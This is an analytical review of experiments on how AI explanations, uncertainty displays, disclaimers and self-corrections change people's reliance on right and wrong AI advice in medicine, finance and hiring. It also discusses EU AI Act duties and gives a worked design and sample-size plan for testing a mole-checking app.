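*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment that tested explanations while members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI. Explanations written by a language model made the public more accurate when the AI was right, but produced the largest fall in accuracy, about 21%, when it was wrong. That figure may include the effect of the wrong advice itself, so it can't be used directly in the formula for net benefit.

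The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing reason. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This seems to conflict with the results from Khanna and colleagues, whose best students lost the most. Those students may have known enough to reach the right answer but lacked the years of practice that would give them the confidence to keep it when a fluent argument pointed elsewhere. The tasks were also very different, since recognising a rash draws on memory for pictures and choosing a drug mostly doesn't.

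*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* compared lay people reading radiology reports with and without explanations of an AI's answers. When people's unaided reading was wrong and the AI was right, 88.9% of final answers were correct with explanations and 76.4% without. This 12.5-point gain is close to the 13.8-point gain for Khanna and colleagues' students in the same situation. Explanations can help most in this situation, so these results indicate the likely size of the benefit but don't measure the harm.

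In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The answers that the misleading explanations argued for made up 70% of the wrong answers from students who saw those explanations, compared with 25% from students who saw none.

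With only 111 students in three groups, the study could easily have missed a 6-point gain from correct explanations. If correct explanations had no benefit, only a perfect AI would be accurate enough to justify them. Each explanation was either entirely right or entirely wrong, which probably made the misleading ones more harmful than a typical explanation with one bad step.

None of these experiments tracked whether anyone was treated or recovered, which is normal for the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions defined success by patients' clinical outcomes. Of the 53 reviewed studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and diagnosis more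 accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or encouraged overreliance.

The review mostly covers clinicians, who can order another test or ask a colleague. A patient using a chatbot at home has fewer ways to catch a mistake, so the same increase in reliance could cause more harm.

### Financial advice after an error

A system can also explain a mistake after making it. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 189 people compared human and algorithmic advisers and initially favoured the algorithm. In the second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and the researchers varied whether the advice was accurate and whether an explanation followed an error.

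A single error lowered trust substantially, accounting for about 14% of the variation in trust between people. Explanations after the error helped trust recover, and there was some evidence that trust ended up higher than before the error. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after an error and regained more after an explanation.

Regulators should worry when people end up trusting an adviser more after it makes a mistake, because the mistake has made its record worse. Higher trust would make sense if the explanation told people when to expect the next error, as the warning about moles under hair did, or if people had underrated the adviser at the start. Otherwise, the mistake has improved the company's reputation without good reason.

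Han and Ko's hypotheses concern trust, satisfaction and how far people intended to rely on the adviser. These are all self-reports, and people who intend to follow advice with imaginary money may not follow it with their own savings. The study is good evidence that explanations can repair an adviser's reputation. It doesn't estimate what the repair costs investors, because that depends on whether they follow more bad advice afterwards.

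### Why people rarely find out

Participants in Han and Ko's experiment learned about the error within the session, but real investors usually don't find out that quickly. Suppose an adviser's picks trail the market by 2% a year, and luck typically moves the yearly result by 10% in either direction. It would take about 100 years of results for the loss to be twice its standard error, so even an investor who checks every share price daily may not know whether the advice was bad.

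In medicine, patients often learn late whether a diagnosis was right. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* used a scenario in which an AI tells a patient with stomach pain that they probably have irritable bowel syndrome. The patient follows a diet and feels better, then gets worse for weeks. The AI changes its diagnosis to coeliac disease about a month after the first one. This patient is fortunate, because they returned to the same system and it corrected its mistake.

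Some errors are never discovered. An employer learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them, and a lender can't find out whether someone it turned down would have repaid. If an algorithm gives good applicants scores that are too low, the employer will reject some of them and have no evidence of a mistake. An explanation that makes the low score more convincing removes one of the few chances to discover that it was wrong.

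Users of the mole app will mostly hear about its false alarms. People who see a doctor after an alarming result soon learn if it was wrong, but people with a missed melanoma may not find out for months or years. Users may therefore decide that the app worries people for nothing and start to ignore its alarming results while still believing its reassuring ones.

Prompt feedback may not be enough either. Khanna and colleagues told their students that they would see the right answer at the end of each case, but explanations still did harm, on average, when the AI was wrong. Fifteen cases with this AI would usually include only about four errors to learn from, and few people choose a mortgage or check a suspicious mole even four times.

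### Whether a duty to explain protects the person affected

The EU's AI Act addresses both overreliance and explanations. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and overrule it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that has used certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

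As of October 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. It is less clear when people will be able to use Article 86 in practice, because it is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on which systems count as high-risk.

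Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. It may make a recruiter more sceptical of every score, and so more likely to overrule accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for the organisations that use them to understand the results and act on them properly. Khanna and colleagues cite this article, describe the Act as requiring explanations everywhere, and present their results as evidence against it. But a company might meet part of the duty by publishing error rates for different kinds of patient, without explaining each answer, so the experiment is evidence against one way of complying. If explanations lead doctors to follow wrong advice, a company could even struggle to argue that they help doctors use the output appropriately.

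Under Article 86, the explanation goes to the person affected rather than the decision-maker. In the hiring study, a bar chart marked one applicant's fluent English as a weakness. Had she seen it, she would probably have objected at once, because she knows how good her English is and has far more reason than the recruiter to spend ten minutes checking. So an explanation that misleads the decision-maker might still protect the person affected.

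That works only if the explanation is faithful and specific enough to contain something she can dispute, and if someone has the power to change the decision. A language model could easily write a polite, plausible paragraph about "the overall strength of the field" that would satisfy many readers and reveal no error. This could leave her worse off than no explanation, because without one she might have appealed.

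The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but medical devices mostly count as high-risk under another part of the Act, which Article 86 doesn't mention. The right also doesn't help the person with the mole who decides not to see a doctor, because no organisation has made a decision it could be asked to explain.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* against relying on after-the-fact explanations of complex, opaque systems such as language models. They blame part of the growth of explainable AI on the EU's earlier data protection law, which they say made companies need explainability for compliance. They would rather have experts test systems against real outcomes and certify the results. Those results would help the person with the mole more than a heatmap would, since they could show how often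 the app misses melanomas. But an applicant whose English the system has misjudged would still need the reasons for her own score, because knowing that the system is right about most people doesn't help her.

None of these experiments tested whether people can use explanations to overturn wrong decisions about themselves. A researcher could test this by giving participants decisions based on their own details, including some the researcher knows are wrong, and showing explanations to a random half of the participants. If explanations protect people, those who see them should contest more of the wrong decisions without contesting more of the right ones.

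## Choosing a remedy and testing it before release

If an explanation makes people accept more wrong advice, the team could keep the explanation and make users think before they see the advice, show how sure the system is, or prompt users to doubt the answer. Most of these remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers, but many make them accept fewer right ones too. The best remedies improve users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity), rather than only changing how readily they accept answers overall (bias).

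### Making users answer first

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the three designs that made people think first (by answering, waiting or clicking) did about equally well, so the researchers mostly report them together. The results below are for the first half of the task, finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
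|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) | not applicable | 64 | 48 |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Found the right ingredient overall (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Having people think first reduced overreliance but didn't make them more accurate overall. The published figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, that loss nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the quarter where it was wrong. Vasconcelos also notes that designs like these reduced reliance on correct predictions.

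If these figures are treated as acceptance rates, sensitivity (d') is about 0.2 when the suggestion appeared at once and 0.5 when people had to think first, while bias (c) moves from about −0.5 to −0.2. So these designs probably changed both. The estimates are rough because people could find the right ingredient without following the AI. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

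Participants rated the system as more complex in designs that made them think first (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 otherwise). People who enjoy mental effort benefited most on the full task, but they also trusted the AI less in these designs (3.56 against 3.89), while trust among the others stayed at 3.93. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

Answering first may help less when users have no real opinion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. This exploratory analysis of 206 answers suggests that someone who is only guessing about a mole would usually switch to the app's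 answer.

### Three remedies on the same questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies among 400 people recruited online. Everyone answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was often wrong by design, and answered again.

One group saw the ordinary advice, which named an answer and explained it. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw red or pink highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty. The fourth group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

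The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions, excluding cases where they already agreed with it. The d' and c values are not from the paper.

| Advice | H (%) | F (%) | Sensitivity d' | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66 | 56 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the answer stated | 58 | 37 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

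All three remedies reduced overreliance on these questions, but Bo and colleagues conclude that they generally did not improve appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice). Highlighting mostly made people stricter. The disclaimer did best and was the only remedy that improved the researchers' main score by a statistically significant amount (p = .04).

That score is H divided by F, which can rise just because people become stricter. In the earlier example, the person who became stricter without judging any better would go from 1.7 to 2.2. The disclaimer also raised d', but only by about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The paper reports 12 comparisons of the main score, so one result at p = .04 is weak evidence that a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen helps people judge advice.

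In the jar experiment, making people finish the calculation themselves changed almost nothing but bias, their overall tendency to rely on advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as relying on it, people relied on 91% of good advice and 85% of bad advice when the advice gave a number. When they had to finish the calculation, they relied on 67% and 57%. Sensitivity, their ability to tell good advice from bad, stayed at about 0.3. Those who had to finish the calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

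### Showing how sure the system is

Showing a system's uncertainty can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the system is usually less sure when it is wrong. A team can check this without recruiting participants by calculating the AUC of the system's confidence scores on cases with known answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If the AUC is close to 0.5, showing the scores can make users stricter or more accepting overall, but it can't help them tell which answers are wrong.

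*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The model was wrong on half the questions. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display.

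None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked the web less, perhaps because reading it felt like checking. The displays used the model's unadjusted uncertainty scores, and language models often give wrong answers low uncertainty scores, so the displays may have had little useful information to show.

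The shading result seems to conflict with that of Bo and colleagues, whose participants relied less on advice with highlighted words. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the advice and used logic puzzles, and either difference could matter. Perhaps some people read highlighting as a warning about the answer, while others assume that the unmarked words are reliable. The colour can also mislead, because a model that splits its probability between "start" and "begin" gives each word a fairly low probability, even though it may assign a high probability to the fact itself.

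Percentages and phrases avoid this problem. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that percentages can improve performance and calibration, but that people can find such precise displays hard to interpret and act on. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did. These phrases still need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

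### Prompts to doubt the answer

Requiring people to justify their decisions produces the clearest rise in sensitivity. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. The main comparison, of 129 students, was between those who only chose which suggestions to accept and those who also had to write a reason for each decision.

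Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 65% and 81% for the other students. By the formulas used earlier, d' was 1.31 with written reasons and 0.49 without, and c was −0.43 with them and −0.63 without. Students had to give reasons for rejecting suggestions as well as for accepting them, so they couldn't avoid writing by rejecting a suggestion. A design that requires reasons only for accepting advice might simply make people reject more of it.

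Many of the reasons students wrote were superficial, so it is unclear why writing them helped. The students may have read more slowly, or expected an instructor to see their reasons. They were taking an advanced data science course and could recognise some of the flaws. A lay user asked to justify accepting an app's mole score might have no reason to give beyond the score itself.

Warnings are easier to add, but users can tire of them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings during chatbot conversations. Thirteen participants described at least one warning as false, irrelevant, inconsistent or overcautious, and 13 found warnings excessive, distracting or badly timed. One participant wanted the warning to show which part of the answer was made up. That would help users judge the answer, whereas a general warning gives them the same reason to doubt everything.

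Questions can annoy users so much that they defeat their purpose. One participant in *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found the AI's doubtful questions so frustrating that they stopped reading them and relied on its opening statement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people were less accurate at spotting fake news when the AI played devil's advocate. That correlation is based on only six cases, so it isn't a strong reason to avoid the approach, but a team that wants to try it should test it first.

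### Chatbots that correct their own errors

A chatbot could also return to a wrong answer and correct it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a scripted false claim about health. One claim was that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew corrected the claim for one group, a web page corrected it for another, and an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected it for the third. Participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7:

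| Who corrected Drew | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging its credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and every group saw an error. Drew's ratings might have fallen in all three groups, but by less when it corrected itself. The published statistics also imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 people.

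Drew was equally capable in all three groups, so the difference in ratings can't reflect a difference in ability. The researchers wrote Drew's correction in advance and never measured Drew's accuracy afterwards. A real correction would be a reason to rate a system more highly, because a system that can find and correct its own mistakes is better than one that can't.

Outside the laboratory, corrections could make a worse system look better. Suppose one chatbot makes two mistakes in 20 answers and corrects neither, while another makes six in 20 and corrects two. A user who can't spot mistakes sees none from the first chatbot and two corrections from the second. One of Sen and Lee's participants wrote that they were more confident in Drew because they knew it could correct misinformation. Someone who reacted that way could prefer the second chatbot, even though it leaves twice as many errors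 uncorrected.

A team adding self-correction should measure what share of errors the system corrects and how often it withdraws correct answers. The higher credibility users give the system is deserved if they estimate the remaining errors accurately and don't accept more of the wrong answers it leaves uncorrected. Self-correction is worth having either way, because it reduces belief in the false claims it corrects.

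### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it seems to change | Cost to the user | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or clicking | Both, with no gain in overall accuracy | Effort | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Writing a reason for each decision | Mostly sensitivity | Writing time | Tao and colleagues |
| Fixed disclaimer | Perhaps sensitivity, on one of two tasks | Almost none | Bo and colleagues |
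| Highlighting uncertain words | Mostly bias, in either direction | Reading time | Bo and colleagues; Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Leaving the answer unstated | Mostly bias | Up to twice the time | Bo and colleagues |
| Wording that matches the system's confidence | Sensitivity | Almost none | Steyvers and colleagues, from selected ratings |
| Arguments for and against | Perhaps sensitivity | Reading time | Palod and colleagues |
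| Links to sources | Sensitivity | Checking the links | Kim and colleagues |
| A warning about the system's limits | Unclear, but trust did not fall | Reading time | Ventura and colleagues |
| Telling users the correct answer afterwards | Reliance follows the system's record | Little, if the answer is available | Jones and colleagues |
| Self-correction | Belief in the corrected error | Almost none | Sen and Lee |

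Links to sources and wording that matches the system's confidence look like the best first choices for lay users, because they can raise sensitivity without much work. But the wording helps only if the system's confidence is informative, and most people don't click on links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim weakly.

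A remedy that makes people stricter about accepting advice is sometimes still worth using. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 points and of wrong advice by 18. If the AI is right 90% of the time, highlighting would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as missing a right one. If the AI is right half the time, accepting a wrong answer would need to do only about 0.8 times as much harm.

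For the mole app, the team could prompt users to doubt the score only when it is reassuring, then check that this hasn't made them more sceptical of alarming scores too.

### Running the test

Suppose the team has chosen a heatmap for the mole app and wants to know whether to release it.

1. Write the release rule before collecting data. It should state how large a rise in acceptance of wrong answers would stop the release, based on what those errors would cost. A team that sees the results first can always find a measure on which the heatmap did well.

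2. Recruit the kind of people who will use the app, and leave out anyone trained in AI or dermatology. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people recruited online went wrong on 75.5% of the questions where an AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors working in their own field. A test on colleagues or doctors could make the heatmap look safer than it is. Paying for right answers may not make careless users careful either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 points without stakes and 16 points with them.

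3. Assign people at random to see the app's answer alone, the answer with the heatmap, or the answer with the heatmap and a remedy. Add a smaller group that judges the moles without the app. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, counting accepted answers doesn't separate reliance from cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. The group without the app shows how often that happens, and nobody in the other groups has to answer first, which would itself be a remedy.

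4. Plant known errors. Use 20 photographs of biopsied moles, four of which the real app got wrong, and show every group the same answers. Half the errors should be missed cancers and half false alarms. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, because they come with the heatmaps that users would actually see. Tell participants at the end which answers were wrong.

5. Take ratings before, during and after the moles. At the start and end, ask how many of the next 20 answers the app will get right. During the session, ask participants what they would do about each mole, and ask a random half how likely the answer is to be right. The other half shows whether being asked makes people more careful.

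6. Tell a random half of each group the biopsy result after every mole. The release decision should depend mostly on the other half, because most users of a mole app won't get prompt feedback.

7. Calculate H and F separately, then d' and c. Do this for reassuring and alarming scores as well as for all the moles together. Compare the final ratings with the app's real accuracy.

8. Bring people back after two weeks with new moles. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes, and a single session would miss this. For half of those who return, remove the heatmap. If they still judge answers better than people who never had one, they have learned something. The dialogues about misinformation built no such lasting skill.

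### How many people the test needs

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with the heatmap, and the team hopes that a remedy will reduce this to 40%. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

judgements = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The formula gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so each group needs about 390 judgements of wrong answers.

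Each person judges four wrong answers. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the correction used earlier for harsh raters gives:

people = 390 × (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 127

Rounding up to 128 lets the team divide each group evenly between feedback and no feedback. The correlation is a guess until the team has run a pilot, and it matters a good deal:

| Wrong answers per person | People per group if the correlation is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 |
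|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 4 | 127 | 185 |
| 8 | 83 | 151 |

With 128 people per group, the team can compare average acceptance across people with and without feedback. Testing whether feedback changes the remedy's effect by 10 points would take about 1,000 people for that comparison instead of 256. The team should also recruit extra people at the start, in case some don't return for the second session. If a quarter drop out, each group has to start with about 171 to end with 128.

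A sample this size can't show that the heatmap is harmless. Even if users accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. The test would probably rule out the 10-point rise used in the harm calculation for moles, but not a 5-point rise. A team that considers a 5-point rise too large needs a larger sample.

### How the test can mislead

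It is easy to mistake user satisfaction for success. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If satisfaction rises while F rises or d' stays the same, users like the explanation but it isn't helping them judge answers. Asking users whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve this. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users and found that those who trusted a system more also felt better able to judge when to trust it. Rehman notes that this feeling may differ from actual calibration. The survey did not record how accurate the systems were.

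Errors in a test can be too obvious to show whether a remedy works. If people who see only the answer accept just 5% of the wrong ones, no remedy can lower that rate by 10 percentage points, and a harmful explanation may look harmless because few people would accept those answers anyway. A pilot should find errors that people who see only the answer accept roughly 30% to 70% of the time.

If the errors are too hard to spot, H and F will be about equal in every group, so d' will stay near zero whatever the screen shows. The team should report these errors separately rather than simply replace them with easier ones, because they may be typical of what users face at home. If no explanation helps users catch them, the app may have to send uncertain cases to a doctor instead of asking users to judge.

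An unrealistic error rate causes two problems. People who get feedback from an app that is wrong half the time may become suspicious in a way that real users wouldn't. Their acceptance of all answers, right and wrong, will fall between the first few moles and the last few. The error rate also changes which users look best if the team combines right and wrong answers into one score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a measure of appropriate reliance that is equivalent to the accuracy of the person and the AI together. These are the scores on such a measure for two imaginary users:

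| User | Score if the AI is right 50% of the time | If it is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 50 | 75 |
| Accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 65 | 67.5 |

The second user judges answers better but gets the lower score when the AI is right 75% of the time. A rise in the combined score could therefore mean only that people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, in which case H and F would both rise.

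Groups can also differ for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the Eurovision study by Spillner and colleagues, people who saw explanations followed the AI less but said they trusted it more. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so those who did may not have been typical. The group with explanations had also judged more songs correctly before seeing any advice (70% against 63%). A team can catch both problems by comparing the groups' first ratings, and by comparing the earlier decisions of people who finished with those of people who dropped out.

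Payment can also distort behaviour. Bo and colleagues paid for a right answer both before and after the advice, and they note that some participants may have given two different answers to improve their chances of earning something. These participants would switch answers often, even to ones that neither they nor the AI had suggested. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would remove this incentive.
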